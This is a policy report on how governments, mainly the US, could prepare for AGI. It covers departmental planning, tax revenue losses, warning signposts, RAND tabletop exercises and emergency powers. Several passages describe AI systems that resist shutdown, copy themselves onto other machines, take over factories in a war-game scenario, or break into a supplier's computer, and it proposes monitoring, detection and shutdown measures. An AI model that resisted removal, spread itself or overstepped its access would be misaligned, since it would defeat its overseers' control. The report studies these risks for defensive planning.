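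Compute left over from research can run AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China uses half a unit for research and the United States matches that, the United States has 8.5 units left and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. This ratio, which comes from Parrack, counts the matching research only once. If five American companies each matched China separately, the ratio would be 13 to 1, still a very large advantage.

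The lead also has to last, and sources disagree about how much export controls help. Anthropic, which benefits when Chinese competitors struggle to get chips, calls American controls "incredibly successful" and wants them tightened. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling.

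The most serious objection is that China could pool its compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one laboratory to match the American frontier. In the example above, a Chinese laboratory with all of China's compute would equal an American one with a ninth of the American total. CSIS thinks China has enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000 chips, and possibly several hundred thousand. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) agrees that China can concentrate resources on a few priority projects, although its smaller total compute limits how many frontier companies it can support and how widely it can deploy their models.

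Pooling will get harder for China if a single training run needs millions of chips by 2030, as CSIS expects on current trends. But as of July 2026 the largest known run was a year old, so China may not have to reach that scale soon. The United States could also lift its cap if its intelligence agencies noticed in time that China was pooling.

Chinese leaders would have to take chips from successful companies to pool them, and there is no public sign that they have done so. An American programme that pooled American chips would give them a strong reason to start.

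## What would each department have to prepare?

AGI would affect most departments through work they already do, such as collecting taxes or fixing insecure software. Much of the preparation therefore means changing existing programmes.

### Five security problems and who owns them

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI laboratory could suddenly supply the equivalent of a million top programmers. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd the month before. Mitre did not assign the five problems to departments, so the departments named below are only the most obvious American candidates.

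| Problem | What might happen | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A first cyber strike disables an enemy's ability to strike back | Pentagon |
| Systemic shifts | Countries that adopt AGI well gain power over those that don't | Pentagon, with the economic departments |
| Empowered nonexperts | AGI coaches amateurs through making malware or a biological weapon | Homeland Security, Health and the FBI |
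| Artificial entities | A system acts on its own and resists being turned off | No clear owner |
| Instability | Rivals misjudge each other's progress and start a conflict | State Department and the intelligence agencies |

No department is responsible for artificial entities, which is a serious gap. The Commerce Department can test a model and the FBI can investigate a break-in, but neither has the job of recovering a system that has copied itself onto computers in several countries. Mitre's list also covers only national security, so a government that used it as its whole plan would leave out taxes, jobs and schools.

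### Defence

AGI could change which weapons and tactics work. Mitre's examples are the balance between precision and mass, between hiding and finding, and between central and local command. The Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that the Pentagon's major weapons programmes take almost twelve years on average to deliver a first usable version, so the Pentagon would struggle to respond quickly. A drone it started designing today might arrive in 2038 with AI chosen a decade earlier.

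The Pentagon would benefit from buying AI separately from hardware. If the contract for a drone requires open connections between its parts, the Pentagon can replace the software every few months and keep the airframe. It already has agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, awarded in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million each.

Doctrine on the use of force needs more precise wording. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but an officer approving 300 targets an hour has only 12 seconds for each. That officer is formally in charge but can do little except trust the machine. A better rule would set a minimum time for each type of decision and require exercises in which people must catch planted errors. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable wanted the Pentagon to hold AI to the standards it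 already applies to weapons, since it would not deploy a missile it did not understand.

They also wanted the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to run regular war games on AI. Both could draw on the experience of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which has run hundreds of simulations for officials and others.

### Intelligence

Intelligence agencies would have to judge how close a foreign laboratory was to AGI. Satellite photographs are of limited use, since a data centre that trains AGI may look like one that runs existing models for customers. Analysts would also need records of chip purchases and enough technical knowledge to follow the laboratory's research.

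SCSP's *Memos to the President* proposes that the agencies that try to stop the spread of chemical, biological and radiological weapons take on AGI as well. They have useful experience with export controls and smuggling. But a thief can copy a model without removing the original, so inspectors can't count models the way they count barrels of uranium. The agencies would do better to concentrate on chips, which are physical and come from few factories.

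A staff of 200 analysts at $300,000 each would cost $60 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $81.9 billion the administration requested for national intelligence in fiscal year 2026.

Agencies also need to warn developers when foreign spies target their models. Agencies can share classified details only with people who hold security clearances, and getting a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. A few people at each frontier developer should therefore have clearances before a warning comes.

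### Homeland security and cyber defence

AI can find software flaws much faster than most organisations can fix them. In a contest that the Pentagon's research agency finished in August 2025, AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, and models have improved a great deal since. A 2021 federal directive normally gave civilian agencies two weeks to fix a newly discovered flaw that attackers were already exploiting, and AI agents could do a lot of damage in that time.

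Writing a software fix is often quicker than installing it. A hospital has to find every machine that runs the faulty software, check that the fix won't break a scanner, and choose when to restart the machines. Governments can speed this up by requiring suppliers to list the components in their software and by letting low-risk systems update themselves. They still need offline ways to pay benefits and admit patients, because a bad automatic update could itself shut systems down. The US government would start from a weak position, since its civilian cyber defence agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

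Homeland security officials also have to expect accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) uses sociologist Charles Perrow's idea that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. AI agents have already deleted companies' code and leaked information, and Jackson expects such incidents to become normal.

He concludes that countries should compete on the benefits of AI minus the damage. A country that gains $500 billion a year from AI but loses $200 billion to accidents and attacks ends up $50 billion worse off than one that gains $400 billion and loses $50 billion. Even ministers who care mainly about winning a race therefore have a reason to fund emergency planning.

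### Energy

AGI might need far more electricity, and grids take years to expand. China has a large head start. According to SCSP, it generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022, while the United States generated 4,439. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office tracking the growth of compute could have predicted the present energy shortage years earlier. The office would cost very little, and its forecasts would also help with ordinary grid planning.

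In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for data centres and power plants, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Preparing federal land saves time, but if a developer leaves after three years, local households could spend decades paying for the power lines. The department can reduce that risk by making developers pay for their connections in advance and by favouring lines that factories and towns could use if AI demand fell.

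### The Treasury: a worked example

The US government relies heavily on taxes on work. Individual income and payroll taxes made up 84% of federal revenue in 2024, according to *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026). Some individual income tax comes from investments, but most comes from wages.

Suppose AI cuts total wages by 10% in one year while economic output stays the same. The Congressional Budget Office's projections for fiscal year 2026, in *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), allow a rough estimate of the loss.

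1. **Wages.** CBO projected revenue of $5,596 billion, or 17.5% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. Wages and salaries are 42% of that, or $13.4 trillion, so a 10% fall is $1.34 trillion.
2. **Payroll tax.** CBO projected $1,826 billion. If payroll tax falls in proportion to wages, the government loses $183 billion.
3. **Income tax.** CBO projected $2,751 billion from individuals. Wages made up about 65% of the income on 2022 tax returns, according to Walker and Muresianu, in *Sources of Personal Income, Tax Year 2022*. If they also produce 65% of the tax, the government loses 10% of $1,788 billion, or $179 billion.

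In billions of dollars, the total loss is

0.1 × (1,826 + 0.65 × 2,751) ≈ 361.

This is about 6.5% of federal revenue and would have added roughly 18% to the 2026 deficit of $1.99 trillion (Reuters, *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion*, 2026). Actual revenue was $5.40 trillion, less than CBO had projected, but only because tariffs fell short. Other taxes brought in slightly more than projected, so the starting figures are probably close enough.

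The government would recover some of the lost tax revenue if the lost wages became profits. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, assume that extra capital income from AI would be taxed at an average rate of about 15%. The wages in this example are taxed at about 27%. The amount recovered depends on how much of the former wages firms keep as taxable profit.

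| Where the lost wages go | Wage taxes lost | Profit taxes gained | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to taxable profits | $361 billion | $201 billion | $160 billion |
| Half to profits, half to customers through lower prices | $361 billion | $101 billion | $260 billion |
| All to customers, or to profits recorded abroad | $361 billion | None | $361 billion |

Lower prices would help shoppers, but they would make a government's debt of more than $40 trillion harder to repay, because revenue would fall while the debt stayed the same.

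The loss of tax revenue also depends on whose wages disappear. In 2026 an unmarried clerk who earns $50,000 and has no other income generates about $11,500 in federal income and payroll tax, counting the employer's share. An unmarried lawyer who earns $300,000 generates about $101,000. If AI replaced six such clerks, the government would lose about $69,000. Replacing the lawyer, who earns as much as all six, would cost it nearly 50% more. Price and Suresh likewise find that losing well-paid office jobs, which AGI could do, would reduce revenue disproportionately.

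### Would growth make up the difference?

The example holds output constant, but AGI would probably make the economy grow faster. The Yale Budget Lab estimates that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their present share of income. CBO expects a $2.2 trillion deficit that year, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), so even the larger gain would cover only about a fifth of it.

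Over a longer period the effect could be much bigger. In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario, productivity grows one percentage point a year faster than the CBO expects and capital owners receive all the extra income. After 30 years, federal debt is 126% of GDP instead of 175%. But in their milder scenario, about three quarters of the improvement comes from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. If voters wanted pensions and public services to keep up with everyone else's income, much of the saving would disappear.

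*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a very large rise in productivity could cut deficits by 5% of GDP by 2036, but that other effects, such as higher interest rates and longer lives, could cancel out more than half of that. A separate Yale study found that generous support for displaced workers could undo the improvement in the debt, according to Fortune (2026).

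The most direct objection comes from the technology think tank ITIF, whose *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) calculates that workers' share of national income would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in one year to push tax revenue below its starting level. To keep revenue below that level for a decade, the share would have to fall to 21%. The share has stayed between 57% and 64% for most of the time since the 1950s, even as computers and the internet arrived.

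That history is a good reason not to rebuild the tax system on a guess. But ITIF's test is too easy, because revenue has to do more than stay above its starting level. CBO expects federal spending to rise by 53% between 2026 and 2036, and a government whose revenue stayed flat for ten years would be in serious financial trouble. That record is also less reassuring for AGI, which could do many of the new jobs that displaced workers would normally move into.

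Price and Suresh recommend that governments rely more on corporate and excise taxes and stop firms from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. OpenAI wants governments to tax automated labour and the investment returns from AI, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets*. ITIF replies that taxing capital more would reduce investment in AI and research. Brookings' *Future tax policy* suggests that AI companies might one day run themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earned, so a tax on profits could also be ineffective.

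Treasuries can prepare without settling this argument. They can model several kinds of job loss, close tax loopholes they would want to close anyway, and draft a law that would shift taxes towards profits or consumption only if wages fell by a stated amount. Employers usually send in withheld tax at least once a month, so a sharp fall in wages would show up quickly. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues report in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most rich countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so the same work would be useful outside America.

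### Labour and welfare

Price and Suresh model AI displacing 10% of the workforce. If that happened at once and nobody found new work, unemployment would rise from about 4.6% to 14%. Unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 but fell by more than half within six months, because many employers took their workers back. Employers that had replaced people with AI would have less reason to rehire them.

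The United States has let one relevant programme, Trade Adjustment Assistance, lapse. It paid for up to three years of training for people who lost their jobs because of international trade. It also gave workers aged 50 and over wage insurance, which covered half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. Workers who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot join.

Dynan and colleagues discuss wage insurance as a response to AI. Under the old formula, ignoring any cap, a worker who went from a $70,000 job to a $50,000 one would get $10,000 a year. A million such claims would cost $10 billion a year. Congress would have to decide whether to cover every lost job, since AI may be only one of an employer's reasons for a layoff. Wage insurance also pays only people who find new work, so it would do little if AGI left too few jobs.

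Retraining has a mixed record. The better programmes prepare people for jobs that local employers are hiring for, and Dynan and colleagues think short courses are more likely to work because people may need to retrain again. Relative to GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies on training and employment services. It could expand the better programmes now, but would have to be careful about promising that a particular job was safe.

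If jobs disappeared permanently, the government would have to choose between options such as public employment, earlier retirement and a universal basic income. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39% preferred a job guarantee in that case and 31% a monthly payment to every adult. Either would need a reliable way to pay people. States can start by replacing old unemployment benefit systems, several of which could not handle the number of claims in 2020.

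### Health

Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable considered biological weapons a central danger and wanted governments to watch for signs of increased activity. Mitre notes that knowing how to make a weapon is different from making one. Health and security agencies can therefore concentrate on the materials needed to make such weapons.

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. The White House's 2025 AI plan recommended that federally funded laboratories buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Congress would have to require screening for all sales to cover buyers without federal money. Better disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment would help against natural outbreaks too.

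AGI could also produce promising drugs faster than regulators can assess them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves about 50 new drugs in a typical year, and a standard review takes 10 to 12 months. In 2025 the FDA introduced a voucher that aims to cut some reviews to one or two months, but this would not shorten the trials that come before review.

Hospitals could set up permanent trial networks that test several drugs against one comparison group. Britain's RECOVERY trial did this for Covid in 2020 and showed within about three months that a cheap steroid saved lives. Such a network would be valuable even if people, rather than AI, discovered all the drugs.

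### Justice

AI makes fraud cheaper, because one criminal can hold thousands of convincing conversations at once. In 2024, Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI. AGI could let criminals commit frauds that now need skilled professionals, such as inventing a company with years of consistent accounts. Justice departments will need their own AI to investigate these cases, and courts will need better ways to check recordings and documents.

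They also need to know who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Suppose a shop uses an agent to order stock, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to get a lower price. The supplier could blame the shop, the company that built the agent or the developer of the underlying model. The European Union's new product liability law, due to apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, though it mainly addresses harm to individuals. American courts will probably settle many such questions case by case, which could take years.

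Lawmakers could require companies to keep records of what their AI agents do. Without these records, a judge may never find out what happened. Many firms are unprepared. Jackson reports that only one in five companies in a 2026 Deloitte survey of AI users had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

### Education

A five-year-old who started school this autumn will probably leave in 2039. Nobody knows what work will be available then, so an education ministry should be wary of building the curriculum around a particular job or AI product. SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) argues that governments cannot wait for certainty before acting on education.

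In September 2025 Estonia began a limited programme to give AI tools to about 20,000 older secondary school pupils and train some 3,000 teachers to use them. Other education ministries could run similar trials, leave some classes unchanged, and compare what pupils in each group can do without AI at the end. Reading, mathematics and the ability to spot a bad argument would be useful in any future. Universities have a harder problem, because students borrow on the assumption that a degree will raise their pay.

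### Foreign ministries

The roundtable distinguished two ways AI could lead to conflict. States might fight over AI, for example by attacking a rival's data centres or cutting off its chips. They might also start a conflict by accident because of how they use AI, for example if a military system mistakes an exercise for an attack. Foreign ministries need supply chain agreements to address the first risk and quick communication to address the second.

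The State Department has run a centre for urgent messages about nuclear weapons around the clock since 1988. A similar desk could handle the AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September, provided its staff could tell a serious report from a trivial one. The department is used to training people long before it needs them, since teaching a diplomat Mandarin takes 88 weeks.

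Roundtable participants also wanted Washington to consult its allies before taking major action on chips or model access. Allies that lost a service without warning would have good reason to buy from someone else.

### How long the work takes

The times below are rough estimates for the United States.

| Function | Preparation | Time needed | Worth doing without AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Contracts that let the military replace the AI in a weapon | 2–5 years | Yes |
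| Intelligence | A unit to track foreign AI and warn developers | 1–2 years | Yes |
| Cyber defence | Faster patching and offline services | 1–5 years | Yes |
| Energy | Sites, power plants and grid connections | 3–7 years | Only if others would use the power |
| Treasury | Revenue models and a draft tax law | Under a year, then Congress | Yes, but not higher capital taxes now |
| Labour | New payment systems and wage insurance | 2–5 years | Payment systems yes, wage insurance perhaps |
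| Health | DNA screening and permanent trial networks | 1–3 years | Yes |
| Justice | Liability rules and records for AI agents | 2–4 years | Yes |
| Education | Trials, teacher training and a new curriculum | 5–13 years | Trials yes, a full redesign no |
| Foreign affairs | Crisis channels and trained diplomats | 1–3 years | Yes |

The workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to prepare for the possibility of AGI within five years. On these estimates, most departments could finish in time if they started now, but new power plants and a new curriculum might not be ready. Departments have no good reason to delay cheap, quick work such as the tax models.

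### Staff, access and suppliers

Every department would need people who understand AI well enough to disagree with a supplier. Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) recommends that Congress require agencies to plan their AI workforce. In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists, mostly on two-year terms. This is a useful start, but a department loses much of what these recruits learn if none of them stay. Permanent posts matter most in testing and procurement, where the effects of a mistake can last for a decade.

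Officials also need secure access to the best models. A tax inspector cannot paste confidential returns into a public chatbot, and a model approved for classified work may be a year out of date when it arrives. Departments could approve the secure computing environment once, then test each new model inside it. They would still have to restrict which data the model could read, since an agent with access to every tax return would be an attractive target for attackers.

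In August 2025 the government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to use ChatGPT or Claude for $1 for the first year. Such prices make it easy to experiment, but they also encourage departments to build their work around a product before they know what it will cost. A sensible contract would include:

- the right to test each new version before using it
- notice before the supplier withdraws a model or changes its behaviour
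- copies of the department's data and instructions in a form that another supplier can use
- records of what AI agents did
- a clear list of permitted uses, agreed before anyone needs the model in an emergency.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed why the last item matters. A department that relies on one developer could lose access to its AI over a disagreement about how the AI is used, even if the technology works.

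Departments can protect themselves against outages by using two AI suppliers. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, a department with one supplier loses more than three and a half days a year, while a department that can switch instantly between two loses less than an hour. But both suppliers may rent the same data centre or share the same security flaw, in which case the second adds little protection. Staff also have to practise switching. For essential services, departments should keep a slower method that uses no AI.

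### Can departments that struggle with today's AI prepare for AGI?

Many departments are still learning to use ordinary AI. Large US agencies reported an average of 211 AI uses each in 2025, and midsize agencies 48, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. These counts are a poor measure of quality, since they can include tools that nobody uses. A sceptical official could reasonably ask why such departments should spend time on AGI.

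AGI would affect departments whether or not they adopted it, so slow adoption is another reason to start early. The Treasury would lose revenue if companies replaced their workers with AGI, even if tax inspectors didn't use it themselves. Fraudsters would use it even if the Justice Department hadn't finished training its staff.

The objection does count against plans that depend on departments using AGI well. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) finds that successful adoption depends on an organisation's routines, data and lines of responsibility. A finance ministry that assumed AGI would soon halve its staff costs would therefore be taking a large risk.

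Pushing AI into every office is not the solution either. Niskanen Center's *AI in government* says suppliers often oversell their products, and advises agencies to start with a problem they need to solve. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that slow adoption could end in a rush after a crisis, when officials would have little time to test what they bought. It suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow. The government would need to arrange their clearances, contracts and conflict-of-interest rules in advance, because many would come from the companies whose products it was about to buy.

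## How would a government know AGI was arriving, and what would it do first?

A government would probably learn about AGI from the company that built it, and later than the company did. Developers test and use their best models in-house before releasing them, so outsiders judge the state of AI from older ones.

Suppose a developer keeps each model in-house for six months, and outside testers then take two more months to publish its time horizon. If horizons double every four months, by then the developer's newest model can complete tasks four times as long as the published horizon. The gap could be wider for AI that speeds up AI research, because a company might prefer to keep that ability to itself than sell it.

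### Five sources of warning

Government testers can examine a model directly if the developer provides it and they think to test the right ability. In the United States, such testing is nominally voluntary, but *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The government may therefore see more than its published rules suggest, though it could still miss a model that a company never planned to release.

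Company staff will usually notice a new ability first, because they use the model every day. A law that California enacted in September 2025 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to send it regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in using their models in-house. But AGI that worked as intended would not count as a safety incident. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their progress when they want public money and to keep quiet about it when they fear regulation.

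Tracking compute can show who might be training an unusually large model. CNAS (2026) calls for the US government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. The Biden administration's 2023 order, no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute xAI later used for Grok 4. A threshold like this misses systems trained with new methods that need less compute. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable also warned that some computing environments are so hard to audit that outsiders may not see what a system is doing or who is responsible for it.

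Intelligence agencies are the main source of information on foreign laboratories. They are less useful for American ones, which include most of the leading laboratories, because American law restricts spying on American companies and citizens.

If a company hides its most capable AI, an employee may be the government's only source, but speaking out can cost that employee money. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until May 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. An employee may also know only one team's work, so officials would have to confirm the employee's claim in some other way.

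Officials should be slow to trust a single alarm from any of these sources. Suppose they put the chance that a certain company has AGI at 5%, and a test detects AGI 90% of the time when it is present but gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. One alarm raises the probability to about 32%, because a false alarm is about twice as likely as a real one. A second alarm from an independent source with the same error rates raises it to 81%. If both alarms rely on the developer's own data, the second adds much less.

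### Signposts and what they would trigger

A signpost is an observable event that officials agree in advance to treat as a sign that AGI is near or has arrived. The Federation of American Scientists suggests tying signposts to AI abilities that matter for policy, such as automating research, working alone for long periods or contributing to military decisions. The thresholds and responses below are invented examples. Each response is mild enough that a false alarm would do little harm.

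| Ability | Example signpost | First response |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI triples a developer's rate of progress, and people only approve its plans | Government testers work on site, and the developer gives notice before training its next model |
| Long independent work | A system finishes four out of five unfamiliar month-long projects without help | The Treasury and the Labor Department update their forecasts of wages and tax |
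| Evading control | In a sealed test, agents copy themselves to other machines and resist removal | The developer cuts its agents off from outside networks, and cyber defence officials rehearse a clean-up |
| Biology | Amateurs with AI complete laboratory work that amateurs without it cannot | The developer limits access, and health agencies step up disease surveillance |
| Military planning | AI plans repeatedly beat those of experienced officers in war games | The Pentagon studies how the system fails before using it in command |
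| Foreign AGI programme | A rival moves most of its advanced chips to one project | Intelligence agencies look for a second source, and diplomats ask for an explanation |

METR found that Anthropic was already advancing about twice as fast as before, so the first signpost may not be far off.

The government should publish the thresholds so that developers and other countries know what to expect, but keep the test tasks secret. It also has to choose who declares that a signpost has been reached, and a minister who had just announced a partnership with the developer would be a poor choice.

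### RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise

RAND has rehearsed what officials might do when the warning is ambiguous. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people, usually playing the president's most senior security officials, spend two hours advising on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The crisis takes an unexpected turn halfway through. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in the first year or so. He says the aim is to prepare for such crises, not to predict them.

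Predd and colleagues ran the "Two Moonshots" scenario six times. In the first half of the scenario, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support.

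Participants had to judge whether either claim was technically believable, and wanted the government to be able to check. Analysts could start checking the Chinese claim by looking at the chips. At the price Berg and Ho used, $200 billion would buy about 4.4 million H100s, and China would have to get that many despite American export controls and find the electricity to run them. The American company had a financial reason to make its claim, so testers would need to test the model on tasks the company had never seen.

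Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American developers. They also discussed giving laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They wanted rules for working with AI companies set before the technology became more powerful, so that a president would not have to invent them during a crisis.

They split over whether falling behind China was a greater danger than threats to humanity. Those more worried about China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Better intelligence on the Chinese programme might not have reconciled them, because they disagreed about what AGI would do to whoever had it.

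They also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they meant different things by AGI. The more aggressive options would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. That is a strong reason to settle some of the procedures in advance, since officials who skip the normal checks because of a company's unverified claim could easily make the crisis worse.

Exercises like this are good at exposing missing information, because people who cannot choose between two options usually say what they would need to know. They are weak evidence of what a real president would do. Nobody plays the Chinese government, so China never responds to American moves, and the game ends before the players face the consequences of their advice. RAND also invented the crisis, so the six runs are no evidence that China is likely to start such a programme.

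### Other rehearsals

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran another RAND scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the game, investigators blamed uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

Players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prepare for trouble around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so players put a high value on tracing attacks quickly. They also listed steps that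 made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres. But they did not know which machines the government could shut down, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible.

The mix of players limits how far these results apply to government. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former American officials, and 11 of those were in the same session. In another session, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

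Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran "Viral Uplift", a scenario from the same series, ten times with 119 participants in all. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or go after the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

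European officials faced a different problem in the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France each had 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded, to launch cyberattacks. Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

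The players had no agreed thresholds, so they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. They could not test the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. Acting against the developer also meant damaging a national asset and admitting that the government had made a mistake. A national AGI programme would create the same conflict on a larger scale. The players did see one advantage in public funding, since a government can demand better information in return.

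Outside RAND, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and Cabinet, helped to run the day-long exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios* in 2025. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) recommend that governments keep running war games on AI-enabled cyberattacks and widen their access to AI expertise.

### A hub, trusted channels and emergency plans

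The Federation of American Scientists proposes a hub for advanced AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The United States set up that centre in 2004, after an inquiry found that agencies had failed to share what they knew before September 11. Its analysts come from many agencies and can combine their information. The centre also plans joint work, but it does not command the agencies that carry it out. The AI hub would collect threat reports, write contingency plans and support exercises, but would not direct AI development. The "Super Intelligence Force" could grow into such a hub, although its current assignment ends in February.

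Bringing the information together does not guarantee that anyone will understand it. After a man tried to blow up an airliner near Detroit on Christmas Day 2009, a Senate inquiry found that the counterterrorism centre had failed to connect intelligence the government already held. An AI hub would have the added difficulty that private companies would own most of the evidence.

The Federation therefore also wants secure channels through which companies could report incidents and worrying behaviour "without fear of unclear or punitive responses". Such protection is hard to promise while the Justice Department is telling companies how it will decide whether to prosecute them. Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that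 they report within ten days, but crimes and accidents do not qualify. A similar scheme for AI could protect a company that promptly reported a dangerous new ability, but not one that had covered up an attack.

A break-glass plan should state what triggers it, who may activate it, what they may do and when their authority ends. Players in "Robot Insurgency" wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. They thought the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the tools to carry it out.

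Existing emergency powers are poorly suited to AGI. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communications during a war or the threat of one, but doing so could cut off hospitals along with a rogue model. No federal law clearly lets a president order a developer to pause a training run.

Congress could create a narrower power. For example, the president could freeze the training, copying and outside use of one named model for seven days, after stating in writing which signpost the model had reached. The developer could challenge the order in court, and only Congress could extend it. The law should also forbid the government from using the frozen model, since an official might otherwise declare an emergency to get hold of it. The end date has to be firm because emergency powers can last for decades. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents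 have renewed it every year since.

### The first 72 hours

Suppose the head of a frontier developer tells the White House that a new model can do almost any intellectual job, and the first evidence looks convincing. Nobody could fully test that claim within a few days, but officials could secure the model, check its most dangerous abilities and avoid alarming other countries. The last column of this sketch shows who would be responsible in the United States today.

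| Hours | Step | Owner today |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Receive the claim and alert the president's senior advisers | Partly. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already talk to developers |
| 0–6 | Stop copying of the model, limit staff access and preserve records | The developer. The government can ask |
| 6–24 | Look for signs that foreign spies have reached the model | The FBI and the NSA |
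| 6–24 | Run prepared, secret tests of AI research, hacking and biology | Partly. The Center and the NSA, if the tests exist |
| 12–24 | Brief congressional leaders | The White House, with no duty specific to AGI |
| 24–48 | Combine the test results with intelligence on foreign laboratories | Nobody clearly |
| 24–48 | Inform allies, and contact China through the new incident channel | Partly. The State Department can call allies, but nobody has publicly taken charge of the channel |
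| 48–72 | Decide whether the developer may use the model for AI research | The developer, by default |
| 48–72 | Tell the public what the government knows | The White House |
| 72 | End, renew or replace each temporary measure | Nobody |

The decision about AI research is the most important one in the table. If the model helps build its successor while officials are still testing it, their results may soon describe an outdated system. The developer should therefore stop using the model for AI research at the start, and the government should decide by the third day whether it may resume. The pause would do the developer little harm even if its claim turned out to be false, because a rival four months behind would gain only three days.

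Officials should also secure the model before telling other governments about it, since the news would attract thieves. But they cannot wait long, because if Beijing learned of the claim from a leak, it might suspect a secret military programme.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

The US government has already handled one dangerous AI discovery in private. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have been telling the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since the summer of 2026 about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

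Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

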